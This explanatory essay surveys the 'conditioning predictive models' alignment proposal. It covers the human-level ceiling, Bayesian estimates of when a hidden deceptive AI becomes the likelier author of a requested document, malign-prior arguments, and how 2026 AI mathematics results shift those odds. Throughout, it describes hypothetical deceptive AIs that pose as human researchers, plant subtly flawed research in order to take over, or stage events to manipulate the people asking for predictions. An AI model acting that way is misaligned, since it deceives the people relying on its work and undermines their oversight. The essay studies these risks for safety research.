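# How capable the work of a predictor can be when it is asked to predict a world without advanced AI

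## Why a world without AI limits the predictor to human-level work

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of documents, mostly from the internet, by adjusting it to better predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). One way to think about the trained program is as a *predictor*: given some text, it outputs what would probably come next in a world where that text exists. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, have proposed asking such a predictor for the documents that human researchers would write in a world with no advanced AI, so that no dangerous AI could be the author. This restriction makes the request safer but limits the quality of the work, because the best available author in a world without AI is a person.

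The proposal developed in online posts over about seven months. Adam Jermyn published a version on 25 June 2022 in *Conditioning Generative Models*, though *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a post from that July, credits the strategy to a writer who goes by Janus. Jermyn (2022) was answering a question from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, and spent most of the post on interviews with an invented AI researcher called Alice and on traps that might get a deceptive Alice to reveal herself. Near the end, Jermyn discussed human researchers in a world that bans machine learning. Four weeks later, in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, Jermyn preferred the human researchers, doubting that any number of traps could guarantee a trustworthy Alice. On 1 September, Lucassen and Hubinger (2022) asked in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*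 how much risk each request carries and when it is worth taking. The next January, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) combined these ideas in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the fullest statement of the proposal.

### What a predictor does with a request

Hubinger and colleagues start from a thought experiment by Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra, in which a model has learned to predict the footage from a camera watching a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens showing the diamond still in place, the footage looks the same as if nobody had come, so the model's prediction is also the same. The model may well represent the theft internally, but it outputs only a prediction of the footage.

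A language model's "camera" is the whole procedure by which events in the world end up as training text. Things happen, people write about some of them, a program collects part of what they wrote, and developers filter the result. To predict the next word well, a model needs some grasp of the circumstances that produced the text, because what people write depends on where they are and what is going on around them. Hubinger and colleagues expect the model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings fairly closely and distant events only roughly.

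Hubinger and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about language models. The alternatives they list range from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive, power-seeking agent. In reply to a reader who found the picture too strong, they said the language of inference was a way to think about predictors, and that they did not expect to find that mechanism literally inside the model.

To *condition* a predictor on something is to give it observations, usually as a prompt, and ask what follows in a world where they occurred. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of a prompt that describes an asteroid about to hit the Earth and ends by introducing an excerpt from the last public broadcast before impact. A good enough predictor writes that broadcast and allows for how society would have changed by then. A predictor can also infer earlier events from later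 ones. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very likely in the ground yesterday, and a predictor that receives only the news of the find will infer this. This makes conditioning useful for research. A user can supply an observation of a researcher starting a project and ask for one from a year later, and the predictor then has to work out what the researcher did in between.

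The predictor fills in whatever is most probable, which may not be what the user hoped for. If it is asked for a lot of paperclips, it predicts somebody going to a shop to buy them. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution and continued with generalities. This was quite a reasonable prediction, because most documents with that title would not contain a solution.

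In practice, the user would have to make up the observations. Lucassen and Hubinger imagine writing fake press statements, news articles and research publications from a world where everyone has suddenly agreed to work on alignment, then ending the prompt with the title of a paper that surveys the decade's progress. Below, the *request* means all of this material together with the document the user wants at the end of it.

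A request can specify observations but cannot establish the facts behind them. In the comments under *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn gave examples of what a user may condition on, such as the existence of physical newspapers reporting that a company, BigLab, has solved alignment, or what a camera ten kilometres above New York would photograph. A user may not condition on "BigLab has solved the alignment problem", because Jermyn could see no way to turn it into something observable. A reader pointed out that BigLab could have announced a solution and been wrong, perhaps because an early deceptive AI had misled its staff. Jermyn fully agreed.

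The same goes for a ban on AI. A user can supply the text of the law, ten years of newspapers that describe its enforcement, and the files of inspectors who found nothing. This evidence makes a world without advanced AI more probable, but it doesn't rule out a secret laboratory or an AI that forged the newspapers. This is why Hubinger and colleagues admit that a user can reduce the probability of a powerful AI in the predicted world, but never to zero. How far it falls depends on how unlikely the observations were to begin with.

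### Why the author has to be human

In a world with advanced AI, AIs write some of the documents, so a predictor that continues a document from that world may be continuing one of theirs. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this is dangerous even though the AI exists only in the prediction. Suppose a user asks for a full solution to the alignment problem, dated one year from now. Humans are very unlikely to produce one in a year, so the most likely author of such a document may be a deceptive AI that wrote it as bait. In Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, the AI poses as a human doing very good alignment research, and the research contains a subtle flaw that lets the AI take over once somebody implements it.

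Hubinger and colleagues think it is dangerous for a predictor of modest ability to try to imitate a malign superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), even if it can't reproduce the superintelligence's tricks. They grant that the predictor will get the details wrong, but they compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, and they think several hundred such researchers could threaten human survival.

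The comparison shows that the output would have hostile aims, but it gives less support to the working rule that reading such an output is always fatal. Lucassen and Hubinger also use this rule and list it among their assumptions. It is a cautious premise for designing a method, but someone who expects careful readers to catch a human-level impostor will find the rest of the argument less pressing.

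A user could also let AIs write the predicted work and try to make it harmless. One way is to accept only proofs that a computer can check. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this would help much, because people know how to formally verify almost none of the output they want from a powerful AI. Another is to ask for worlds where developers have built AIs using a method that makes them aligned. But the user would already need a good idea of what that method is, and it is then unclear why they wouldn't simply build the aligned AI. Hubinger and colleagues keep the second option as a fallback in case a request meant to exclude AIs fails to do so.

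They also give a more general reason for keeping AIs out. Asking a predictor about the real future is fairly safe if that future will contain only well-behaved AIs, but very dangerous if it will contain malign ones. Predictors used this way would help only where things were going to turn out well anyway, so the method would not lower the overall risk. To be useful, a request has to shift the prediction away from the future the world is actually heading toward.

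So far this excludes only malign AIs. Hubinger and colleagues exclude powerful AIs altogether because predictions can affect what they predict. In their example, a model forecasts a fall in the stock market, people sell because of the forecast, and the market falls. A model that takes such effects into account might favour forecasts that make themselves true, and so steer events towards an outcome that no human chose. Setting the request in a world where people ignore the model's output isn't enough, because other predictors in that world may be anticipating that output and influencing people themselves. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to have the model predict an *AI-free world*, in which no advanced AI exists and humans write the documents.

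The *predicted author* is the person, group or AI that the predictor infers wrote the text. In a world without AI, the predicted author is one or more people, so the text is only about as good as they could make it. Demanding something better does not make those people more capable, and at some point it makes a different author more probable.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, the most likely explanation for an exceptionally strong game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a machine, because the set of possible players had changed. A user can request superhuman work, and a capable predictor may well supply it, but the quality of the work is then evidence that no human did it. A prompt full of newspapers about an AI ban is evidence for a human author, but past some level of quality, the evidence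 from the work itself outweighs it. The *human-level ceiling* is the limit on what a user can get while the predicted author stays human.

### An able predictor with a less able author

This is different from claiming that a model trained on human writing can never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Yudkowsky (2023) argued against that claim in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. (GPTs are OpenAI's language models.) Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Writing the list only requires multiplying primes, but predicting it from left to right requires recovering the primes from their product, which is far beyond any human when the primes are large. Similarly, scientists writing a results section only have to record how the experiment came out, whereas the predictor has to foresee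 it. Training a model to predict the next word therefore continues to reward extra ability well after the model has surpassed the people who wrote the text.

Some replies to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* dispute Yudkowsky's stronger claim that the training task is harder than being an actual human. One critic objects that being a human is also a task with no upper limit, since more capable people do better at it. The critics still accept that greater ability is rewarded beyond human level, and the argument about predicted authors depends only on that point.

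A predictor that could solve a problem outright should still output an unsuccessful paper when it is asked to predict the work of a researcher who couldn't solve it. Yudkowsky gives the example of an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes they will make, and who can play those mistakes on stage without being prone to them herself. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if nobody alive could plausibly do a task at a superhuman level, a user can't get that level of work by asking about the present, even if the predictor is capable of it. A better predictor makes the predicted researchers more realistic, including in where they make errors, but not more capable. A poor predictor will produce worse work than the people it is predicting. The lower of the two abilities, the predictor's or the predicted author's, roughly determines the quality of what the user receives.

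All of this concerns a model that really is predicting. But after the prediction stage, companies fine-tune their language models on selected examples and use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's account of how such stages make AIs more than next-word predictors. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's argument wrote that by 2024 the limits of a model trained purely on human text had become an academic question.

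Hubinger and colleagues describe two possible effects of further training. It may just be another way of conditioning the model, which would then still predict some author and still be limited to human-level work. Or it may turn the model into something that isn't a predictor. They concede that none of their safety measures would apply in that case, and the reason for expecting a human-level limit would no longer hold either. In 2023 they were unsure which description fits RLHF.

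### How high the ceiling is

People's abilities vary widely, so "human level" needs a definition. Hubinger and colleagues define two levels. *Median human level* is what a typical person would produce, and without careful conditioning they would expect requests beyond it to be unsafe. *Top human level*, which they call "max human", covers any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, "say e.g. five years". Wording requests carefully is meant to raise the limit of safe use from the median level to the top level.

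Human-level work covers a wide range. A hundred of the best mathematicians and computer scientists, with five undisturbed years and all the money they needed, might produce a good deal of useful alignment research, while a typical person who sat down to write about alignment would probably produce none. This range also helps to explain why Hubinger and colleagues describe their target as "slightly superhuman". They mean superhuman at individual tasks, which is compatible with a human-level limit because an ideal team of humans can presumably outdo any single real person at many tasks.

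The five years are only a suggestion, with no derivation behind the number. Elsewhere, the same work sets the outer limit at what any conceivable human society could do, which is much more generous because a society can be larger than any research group and can keep working for centuries. (Jermyn's first version of the proposal had researchers at work for 2,000 years.) The author must still be human, but a user can try to raise the limit by asking for more capable people, more people or more time, as long as humans remain the most probable explanation of the request.

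They acknowledge that no amount of this removes the limit. They call the approach "not an indefinitely scalable alignment solution" and repeat the admission in their conclusion. Once a model can do things that no conceivable group of humans could, conditioning can draw out those abilities only by making an AI the predicted author. They hope that the first language models with the power to transform society will have abilities below top human level, and that people can use those abilities, through safe requests, to help align the more powerful models that come next. In 2023 this was a guess about models that nobody had yet built, and the plan also depends on the predicted humans' work being good enough to speed up alignment research.

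## How unlikely a request can be before a hidden AI explains it better

A user who wants better work than the real world is on course to produce has to describe a world that is doing better, and such worlds are unlikely. Suppose the request opens with ten years of newspapers in which every major government agrees to stop building AI and to pay for alignment research. A good predictor looks for the most probable explanation for those newspapers. The governments may really have agreed, or an AI may have secretly taken control of that world and be arranging events so that people elsewhere who ask for such a prediction will read text that it wrote. An AI that the predictor supposes is secretly causing the observations is called a *hidden AI*. Both explanations seem unlikely, and the predictor has to compare their probabilities.

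### The calculation

Lucassen and Hubinger make the comparison with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation given some evidence. That probability is the explanation's prior probability (its probability before the evidence) multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by the sum of the same products for all the explanations.

Let n be the predictor's prior probability that the world contains no hidden AI, so that a hidden AI has a prior probability of 1 − n. Let c be the *natural probability* of the request, meaning how likely the observations are if no hidden AI arranged them. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that a hidden AI knows what users will ask for and can make it happen, so if there is a hidden AI, the observations have a probability of about 1. The product for the natural explanation is n × c, and the product for the hidden AI is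 (1 − n) × 1. The chance that a human wrote the output is therefore

nc / (nc + 1 − n)

If n is 0.99, then 9,900 of 10,000 possible worlds have no hidden AI and 100 do. If c is 0.01, the requested observations turn up in 99 of the 9,900 worlds without a hidden AI and in all 100 worlds with one, so a human is the author in 99 of 199 cases, or about 50%. That share rises to about 91% (990 of 1,090) if c is 0.1 and falls to about 9% (about 10 of 110) if c is 0.001.

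The chance of a human author for some other values of n is as follows.

| | c = 0.1 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| n = 0.99 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| n = 0.9 | 47% | 8% | 0.9% |
| n = 0.5 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

Making a request ten times less likely raises the odds that a hidden AI is behind the result about as much as making such an AI ten times more likely to exist. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* lists two ways a user can accidentally bring in a deceptive AI. One is asking about the distant future, which lowers n because somebody has had more time to build such an AI. The other is asking for something improbable, which lowers c. In an extreme case, the user asks for a world where research from five years ahead suddenly appears today, which is so unlikely to happen naturally that a powerful AI is almost certainly involved.

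Every detail that a user adds to the description also lowers c. Lucassen and Hubinger therefore recommend thinking through specific mechanisms while planning, to help estimate probabilities, but then asking for the broadest condition that would still give the wanted result. Other factors raise c. The predicted humans only have to write the solution down, so a plan that would solve alignment on paper but fail politically is still worth predicting. The predictor may also find a natural explanation that the user didn't think of. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model given unusually good alignment research might infer a world where the whole field is further along, which would make the research less surprising and limit how strange the prediction can get.

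### The lower limit on natural probability

The two explanations are equally probable when nc = 1 − n, or c = (1 − n)/n, which is the odds of a hidden AI. For n = 0.99, this is 1/99, or about 1%. Hubinger and colleagues give nearly the same limit. They say that if the observations are less probable than the model's baseline probability that a malign superintelligence already exists, the user should expect that superintelligence's output. They call this baseline a floor because no observation of the future can push the chance of an AI author below it. Even when c = 1, the chance of a human author is only n.

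A user who took this limit as a safety standard would be accepting a 50% chance that a hidden AI wrote the text. If reading such text is fatal, as these authors assume for planning purposes, most people would want much better odds. At n = 0.99, c has to be at least 0.09 for a 90% chance of a human author, and at least 0.19 for a 95% chance. A careful user of that model can therefore ask only for something that has a one in five chance of happening by itself, or perhaps one in ten, which is not a big improvement on the real world. At n = 0.999, the minimum c for a 95% chance falls to about 0.02, so the limit depends heavily on n, which nobody has measured. Lucassen and Hubinger list as an open question whether anyone can safely test a model's prior for a hidden AI.

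How much risk is worth taking also depends on the user's alternatives. Lucassen's rule is to multiply the probability of a hidden AI by the probability that the best alternative strategy succeeds, and to reject any request whose natural probability, c, is below the product. The probability of a human author is c divided by the probability of a hidden AI. If this is lower than the alternative's probability of success, the alternative is better, even on the generous assumption that a human author always solves the problem.

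Suppose n is 0.99 and the alternative would succeed 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. The rule then excludes requests with a natural probability below 1/99 × 1/9, or about 0.1%. The cut-off is 1% if the alternative would succeed half the time and 9% if it would succeed 90% of the time. One alternative is to stop making requests. This becomes more likely to succeed as useful work accumulates, so the cut-off rises until no further prediction is worth the risk.

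Lucassen and Hubinger doubt that anyone should go near the cut-off, since doing so would need "extraordinary confidence" in the forecasts behind it. The rule also counts only the chance of success, so it treats all failures alike. An ordinary failure of a research programme may leave people a few years to try another one, whereas they assume that a manipulated output means losing immediately. Anyone who cares about that difference would need a higher cut-off.

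### Predicting a plan or carrying it out

People could try to get governments to coordinate on alignment instead of predicting a world where they do. Lucassen and Hubinger compare these options on the assumption that the real world contains no hidden AI, because if it does, the choice makes no difference. The plan succeeds in reality with probability c, and the prediction succeeds with probability nc/(nc + 1 − n), where n is the probability the predictor assigns to there being no hidden AI. The prediction is therefore better whenever c is below 2 − 1/n. At n = 0.99 it is better for almost any plan, at n = 0.9 for plans with less than an 89% chance of working, and at n = 0.5 or lower for none.

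The gain is largest for the plans least likely to work. A plan with a one in a thousand chance of working in reality has a 9% chance as a prediction at n = 0.99, about ninety times better. Someone might therefore still consider a request that has a 91% chance of returning a hidden AI's text, though this would make sense only if every alternative were nearly hopeless.

Most plans have parts that are harder than others, and a user could predict some and carry out the rest. Lucassen and Hubinger take a plan with an easy step, which succeeds with probability 0.9, and a hard step, which succeeds with probability 0.1. The steps are independent, and both must succeed. They give a formula for each way of dividing the work. Writing x for the easy step's chance and y for the hard step's, and setting n to 0.9, the results are:

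| Method | Formula | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Predict both steps together | nxy / (nxy + 1 − n) | 45% |
| Carry out the easy step, predict the hard one | x × ny / (ny + 1 − n) | 43% |
| Predict each step separately | nx / (nx + 1 − n) × ny / (ny + 1 − n) | 42% |
| Carry out both steps | xy | 9% |
| Predict the easy step, carry out the hard one | nx / (nx + 1 − n) × y | 8.9% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from predicting the hard step. Predicting the easy step alone is slightly worse than doing everything in reality, because it replaces a 10% chance of ordinary failure with an 11% chance of a hidden AI. Predicting both steps together always beats predicting one and carrying out the other. Lucassen and Hubinger found this strange, because it means a user who already has a decent solution to half the problem should still ask for a solution to the whole.

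Separate predictions do better when every step is hard. If each of two steps has a 10% natural probability, predicting them together means asking for something with a 1% natural probability, and at n = 0.9 the chance of success is about 8%. Predicting them separately gives about 22%. In general, separate predictions win when the two steps' natural probabilities add up to less than 2 − 1/n. These figures assume that whether a hidden AI is present in one prediction is independent of whether one is present in the other.

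### Why an AI would stage the scene

The calculation depends heavily on assuming that a hidden AI would produce the requested observations with certainty. If it would do so with probability q instead, the chance of a human author becomes nc/(nc + (1 − n)q). With n = 0.99 and c = 0.001, that chance is 9% when q is 1, 50% when q is 0.1, and 91% when q is 0.01. A user with good reason to think that q is small could therefore ask for much less likely worlds.

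One reason to doubt that q is close to 1 is that the AI has no obvious motive. It exists only in the prediction, and in its own world it has already won. Lucassen and Hubinger answer that the AI might suspect that its world is a prediction, in which case its text is its only way to influence the people who asked for the prediction. It might also reason that its choices are linked to those of similar agents elsewhere, and so act for their common benefit (evidential cooperation in large worlds). Or it might accept a loss in its own world because a policy of accepting such losses brings gains in worlds where it doesn't exist. If it controls whole galaxies, it gives up very little by pretending to do alignment research for a thousand years.

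Hubinger and colleagues add that the argument doesn't require most malign AIs to care about any of this, only that some would and that the predictor allows for it. This shows only that q is above zero, which is a weaker claim than the one in the formula. If one hidden AI in a hundred would go to the trouble, q is at most about 0.01 (leaving aside worlds where an uninterested AI happens to produce the same observations), and the lower limit on c falls by a factor of a hundred.

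The idea comes from a 2016 argument by Paul Christiano about ideal predictors. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, retells it as a story in which humanity asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether to go to war with aliens or give in to their demands. The oracle reasons that civilisations elsewhere probably run millions of simulations of moments like this one, since each takes little compute, so it is probably in a simulation itself. It guesses that the simulators would prefer the aliens to win and would reward the advice to surrender. It therefore predicts that surrender will turn out well. The humans are not in a simulation, so they surrender and lose their territory.

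Lucassen and Hubinger exclude this story by assuming that their model cannot consider the possibility that aliens are simulating its whole world. Their hidden AI must have arisen inside the predicted world, which is a much more ordinary assumption. Matolcsi also thinks the alien version probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the intermediate term.

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a post by a former sceptic, comes to a similar view. According to the post, the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but the manipulators would have to meet several conditions. Their universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly. They must have a lot of computing power and care a great deal about influencing other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rival manipulators. The post’s guess is that the problem does not arise in practice. Most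 of these conditions do not apply to a hidden AI inside the predicted world, but it still has to care about people it will never meet.

### Whether it could foresee the request

A hidden AI also has to know what was requested in order to stage it, as Jermyn pointed out in a comment under *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. If the AI can only guess the request with probability p, the evidence in its favour shrinks from 1:c to p:c, and could even count against it. Hubinger and colleagues agree that the lower limit would fall accordingly. Jermyn proposed preparing ten strategies that would all work and picking one at random, so that the AI has at most a one in ten chance of guessing it. There might even be a thousand weather patterns, any of which would nudge politics in a useful direction.

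Lucassen replied with an example in which the user chooses at random among four helpful events, each with a natural probability of 1/8. The events have to be mutually exclusive, because otherwise a hidden AI could arrange them all. The AI guesses the chosen event with probability 1/4, so the evidence favours a hidden AI by 1/4 to 1/8, a factor of two. If the user instead asked for a world where any one of the four events happens, the natural probability would be 1/2 and a hidden AI would arrange it with certainty, so the factor would again be two. Choosing at random is therefore no better than making a less specific request. Jermyn found this clear, but Lucassen still wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on the idea, since more complicated cases might allow a real gain.

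The c in the formula should cover only the features that a hidden AI would have a reason to stage, such as the sudden agreement between governments and the very good research. The user wants these same features, so the AI would not need to guess much. The c should leave out the exact wording of ten years of invented newspapers, even though the natural probability of that wording is almost zero. An AI that wants to look like a successful alignment project is probably no more likely than real journalists to choose those particular sentences, so the wording doesn't favor either explanation. If the AI could foresee every word, any long prompt would point to a hidden AI.

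### The model's probabilities count

Both n and c are the predictor's estimates. A user writing a request can only guess at them, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that these guesses could be badly wrong. They discuss asking for a world in which a nuclear war sets back AI development while some alignment researchers survive and keep working. A model that understands international politics much better than people do might assign nuclear war a tiny probability, smaller than that of a hidden AI, even if people think such a war is not all that unlikely. At n = 0.99, a user who believes that c is 0.1 would put the probability of a human author at 91%. If the model's value for c is 0.001, the probability is actually 9%, and the output might not look any different.

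Hubinger and colleagues think a user should be able to get the model's probabilities beforehand and check them when the predictions are about the future. They expect this to be much harder for alternative versions of the present, where the model already has information showing that the events didn't happen.

A well-informed model could also be safer than the user fears. Lucassen and Hubinger define n as the chance that an unconditional prediction is free of a hidden AI, given that the real world is free of one. A model that knows the real world in great detail might be able to tell that no hidden AI is running it, and n would then be close to 1 for any world that resembles the real one. This would not help with a very different world, where the model's detailed knowledge no longer applies.

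### Whether strange worlds favour a hidden AI

The comments under *Conditioning Generative Models* contain an early dispute over why a predicted world might forbid people to run their own simulations. One commenter guessed that such a world would have a powerful religion that distrusts computers, which would look odd but shouldn't stop its people from solving alignment. Another thought it more likely that a deceptive AI had taken over a few years earlier and was putting the world through "a bunch of weird dances" to get itself simulated and copied into the real one.

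The second commenter appealed to Christiano's argument about the Solomonoff prior, a way of assigning prior probabilities that gives more weight to explanations a shorter computer program could generate. Someone replied that a language model gets its expectations from enormous amounts of text, and that there is no reason to expect it to favor short programs. They also asked why an AI staging strange events should be more likely than humans doing something strange.

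Neither side can say in general how unlikely a request can be before a hidden AI explains it better. The commenter who feared the AI also gave a reason that does not involve short programs. The present world is presumably safe. If a predicted future gets little of its probability from the present world, the rest has to come from other pasts, many of which may be dangerous. This is correct, but how much the dangerous pasts contribute depends on the probabilities. If the computer-hating religion has a one in a thousand chance of arising naturally, and an AI that would stage exactly that religion has a probability of one in a million, the natural explanation is a thousand times more likely. If the two figures were reversed, the AI would be a thousand times more likely.

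In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue against Christiano's version and several related worries. They consider a model trained to imitate humans. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that did so would be imitating humans very poorly, and training pushes models to imitate well. They therefore want any argument to the contrary to be unusually careful.

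In Christiano's version, a predictor might explain its training data by supposing that intelligent beings somewhere are broadcasting it because they hope a predictor will simulate them and trust them at an important moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to choose Earth's data from some range of important and exploitable worlds. It would be simpler for the predictor to suppose that the data comes straight from that range, with no beings involved. If the explanation with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives too.

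This is a strong argument about real text. Humans did write it, so the human explanation fits all of it without a manipulator. But a request consists of newspapers that no one ever published. The true explanation is that a user made them up, and the user hopes the model will ignore this. None of the remaining explanations is true, so none has that advantage over the others. Cohen and Hutter give a reason to expect a high n, at least for a model trained on human text, but they do not show that such a model would still favor the human explanation for a request with a very low c.

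They also reply to the possibility that a model takes its own output to be part of a story about a superintelligence. They think this is unlikely unless the prompt sets up such a story, and even then the model would be imitating a human author. A novelist can describe an AI taking over a fictional world but cannot write a plan that works in the real one. If the same limit applies to a hidden AI's text, that text may be less dangerous than Lucassen and Hubinger assume. This depends on the model having learned mainly from humans, and Hubinger and colleagues expected the share of AI-written text in training data to grow.

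### What the results of 2026 change

Hiding an AI takes a conspiracy, and a predictor no longer has to assume one to explain a brilliant piece of mathematics. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which had been open for decades. The conjecture holds that every space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the release included a proof that one such space does not, which disproves the conjecture. The proof uses Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and the checker accepted it. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026), credits the result to an internal OpenAI model and notes that all six papers name only OpenAI as the author. It compares the problem's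 difficulty to that of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on with the help of Anthropic's model Claude.

A predictor whose data includes such results will treat a request differently from a predictor whose data ends in 2022. Suppose a user asks for a proof of some other famous conjecture, dated this month. Suppose also, with invented figures, that humans working without AI have a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing such a proof this month, and an AI company's model has a 1 in 10 chance of producing one. If a proof appears, its author is human only about 1% of the time, even if the predictor assigns no probability to a hidden AI. Computers became the more likely source of exceptionally strong chess moves much earlier.

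An AI author of this kind is less alarming than a hidden AI, because it has not taken over the world, it may be well behaved, and a computer can check its proof. But the user can no longer trust the text on the grounds that a human wrote it, and a computer can't check most alignment research. How far the inference extends to alignment research is less certain, since success in mathematics is only partial evidence of success in a field where results are harder to verify. Even so, for a predictor whose training data covers the Poincaré papers, AI help is a plausible explanation for any outstanding technical work dated 2026 or later.

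These results also affect n. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues warned that uncertainty about what other laboratories were doing could by itself make the probability of an unknown powerful AI quite high. The Poincaré papers came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so a predictor can now be fairly sure that companies have AIs more capable than the public ones. Those AIs may not be malign or able to fake a decade of newspapers, so 1 − n should be much smaller than the chance that they exist. But even a small rise in 1 − n can matter. If n drops from 0.99 to 0.9, the chance of a human author falls from 91% to 47% for a request with a one in ten natural probability.

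A user might respond by adding a ban on AI to the request, which works best if the ban starts early enough. Jermyn had already advised in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* that when a request contains both a brake on AI and an improbable change in society, the brake has to come first, so that no AI exists that could have caused the change. This refers to the order of events in the predicted history, since Bayes' rule gives the same answer whichever piece of evidence the predictor sees first. A ban that begins in 2027 comes after powerful models already exist, and one of them could be keeping the ban in place.

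A ban that begins in 2015 avoids this, but it contradicts the model's training data. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model trained on data up to 2022 and asked about a nuclear war in 2020. Its predictions might follow the alternative history, or they might treat the war as a sign that a superintelligence has tampered with the past. They also consider training a model only on data from before a chosen date and asking it about later years. That data would include no theorems proved by AI and little to suggest a hidden AI. There would also be much less of it, and Hubinger and colleagues expect this could make the model considerably less useful than its competitors.

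## Asking for an abler author

A user who wants better work from an AI-free world can ask for an abler author. The user can name a real expert or institution, list the degrees and prizes of an invented author, or include work that only a very able person could have done. Each of these makes an able author more probable. But very able people are rare, so asking for one can also lower the request's natural probability and make a hidden AI more likely. How much it does so depends a lot on how the user asks.

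### Claims, proofs and open problems

The simplest method is to have the author claim to be capable. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn imagines a prompt that opens an interview with Alice, who introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher, and supposes that her answers do well on a set of test tasks. Even then, Alice could be a capable researcher who wants to help, a deceptive AI that is playing along until it can take over, or "Confused Alice", a human who believes the claim but is overconfident and got lucky on the test.

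A claim like Alice's is weak evidence that she is outstanding. Suppose that one researcher in 1,000 is outstanding and would say so, and that one in 50 of the others would say the same. Among 1,000 researchers, about 21 would make the claim and one of them would be outstanding, so a predictor that sees only the claim should give Alice about a 5% chance of being outstanding. A prompt that tells a model it is a leading expert is similarly weak evidence, if the model treats that line as evidence about who is writing. Jermyn's July 2022 post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a similar problem with character. A prompt that asks for a good person may produce the writing of someone who only thinks of themselves as good.

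To make Confused Alice less likely, Jermyn adds 132 mathematical theorems to the request, together with Alice's proofs of them. Someone who wrote all those proofs is very probably good at mathematics. This helps to the extent that mathematical ability goes together with ability at alignment research. However, the user has to supply the proofs, so the theorems must be ones that people have already proved, and Alice can't come out much more capable than the best humans. (A predictor might also suspect that Alice copied some of the proofs from a textbook.)

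Jermyn's next version has Alice solve 47 open problems in mathematics and alignment. The request describes her solutions as confirmed by three machine proof checkers and seven well-regarded researchers, but doesn't include them. The user can ask for a more capable author this way because they no longer need to know the answers. They can pick problems that nobody has solved, including some that may be too hard for any human.

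It is also riskier. The user now sees only reports about the proofs, and Jermyn points out that Alice could have taken over the world and manipulated the researchers and the proof checkers into giving those reports. Even without manipulation, 47 solved problems are a lot for one person, so the record is evidence that the author is an AI. It would be strong evidence for a predictor whose training data includes the Poincaré papers of December 2026.

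Jermyn's remedy is to start the interview by asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them in the real world. If the user's proof checker is reliable, nobody inside the predicted world can interfere with it. But a hidden AI could provide a correct proof as easily as a human genius could, so the check does little to rule out an AI. It is more useful as a test of the predictor. If the predictor can't solve the problems itself, it will write faulty proofs even when the request describes a brilliant author, and the user learns that asking for such an author added risk without any benefit.

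### How the cost rises with ability

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a demand for ability becomes unsafe. Suppose research ability follows a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve with about two thirds of people within one standard deviation of the average and very few far from it. Suppose also that the predictor gives a hidden AI a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, that such an AI would meet any requirement, and that without one the author is a random researcher. Bayes' rule then gives these results.

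| Required author | Standard deviations above average | Chance of an AI author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.3 | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 | 99% |

Asking for a 1-in-a-million author instead of a 1-in-1,000 author adds only 1.7 standard deviations of ability, but it raises the chance of an AI author from 9% to 99%. Each additional standard deviation reduces the share of people who qualify by a larger factor. The first 2.3 reduce it by a factor of 100, and the next 2.4 by another factor of 10,000. A human who qualifies will also usually be only slightly above the threshold. The 1-in-1,000 threshold is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the people who pass it average about 3.4.

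By comparison, Alice's bare claim leaves only a small chance that the author is an AI, about 0.5% if 21 researchers in 1,000 would make the claim. The chance is small because many people who don't deserve to make the claim would make it too. As long as the author is an unknown person, evidence that narrows the field of candidates by some factor makes the request less likely by about the same factor.

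The table's chance that the author is an AI depends only on how rare the required author is. The bell curve determines how able an author of that rarity is. If a few researchers are far more productive than a bell curve implies, the user gets considerably more ability at the same risk.

### Naming someone who exists

The world has about eight billion people, so about 8,000 of them have abilities that only one person in a million has. In the example, it was improbable that an unidentified author would be one of them. If the request names one of these people, the predictor already knows from its training data that they exist and roughly how able they are. The remaining improbability is that this person writes the requested document.

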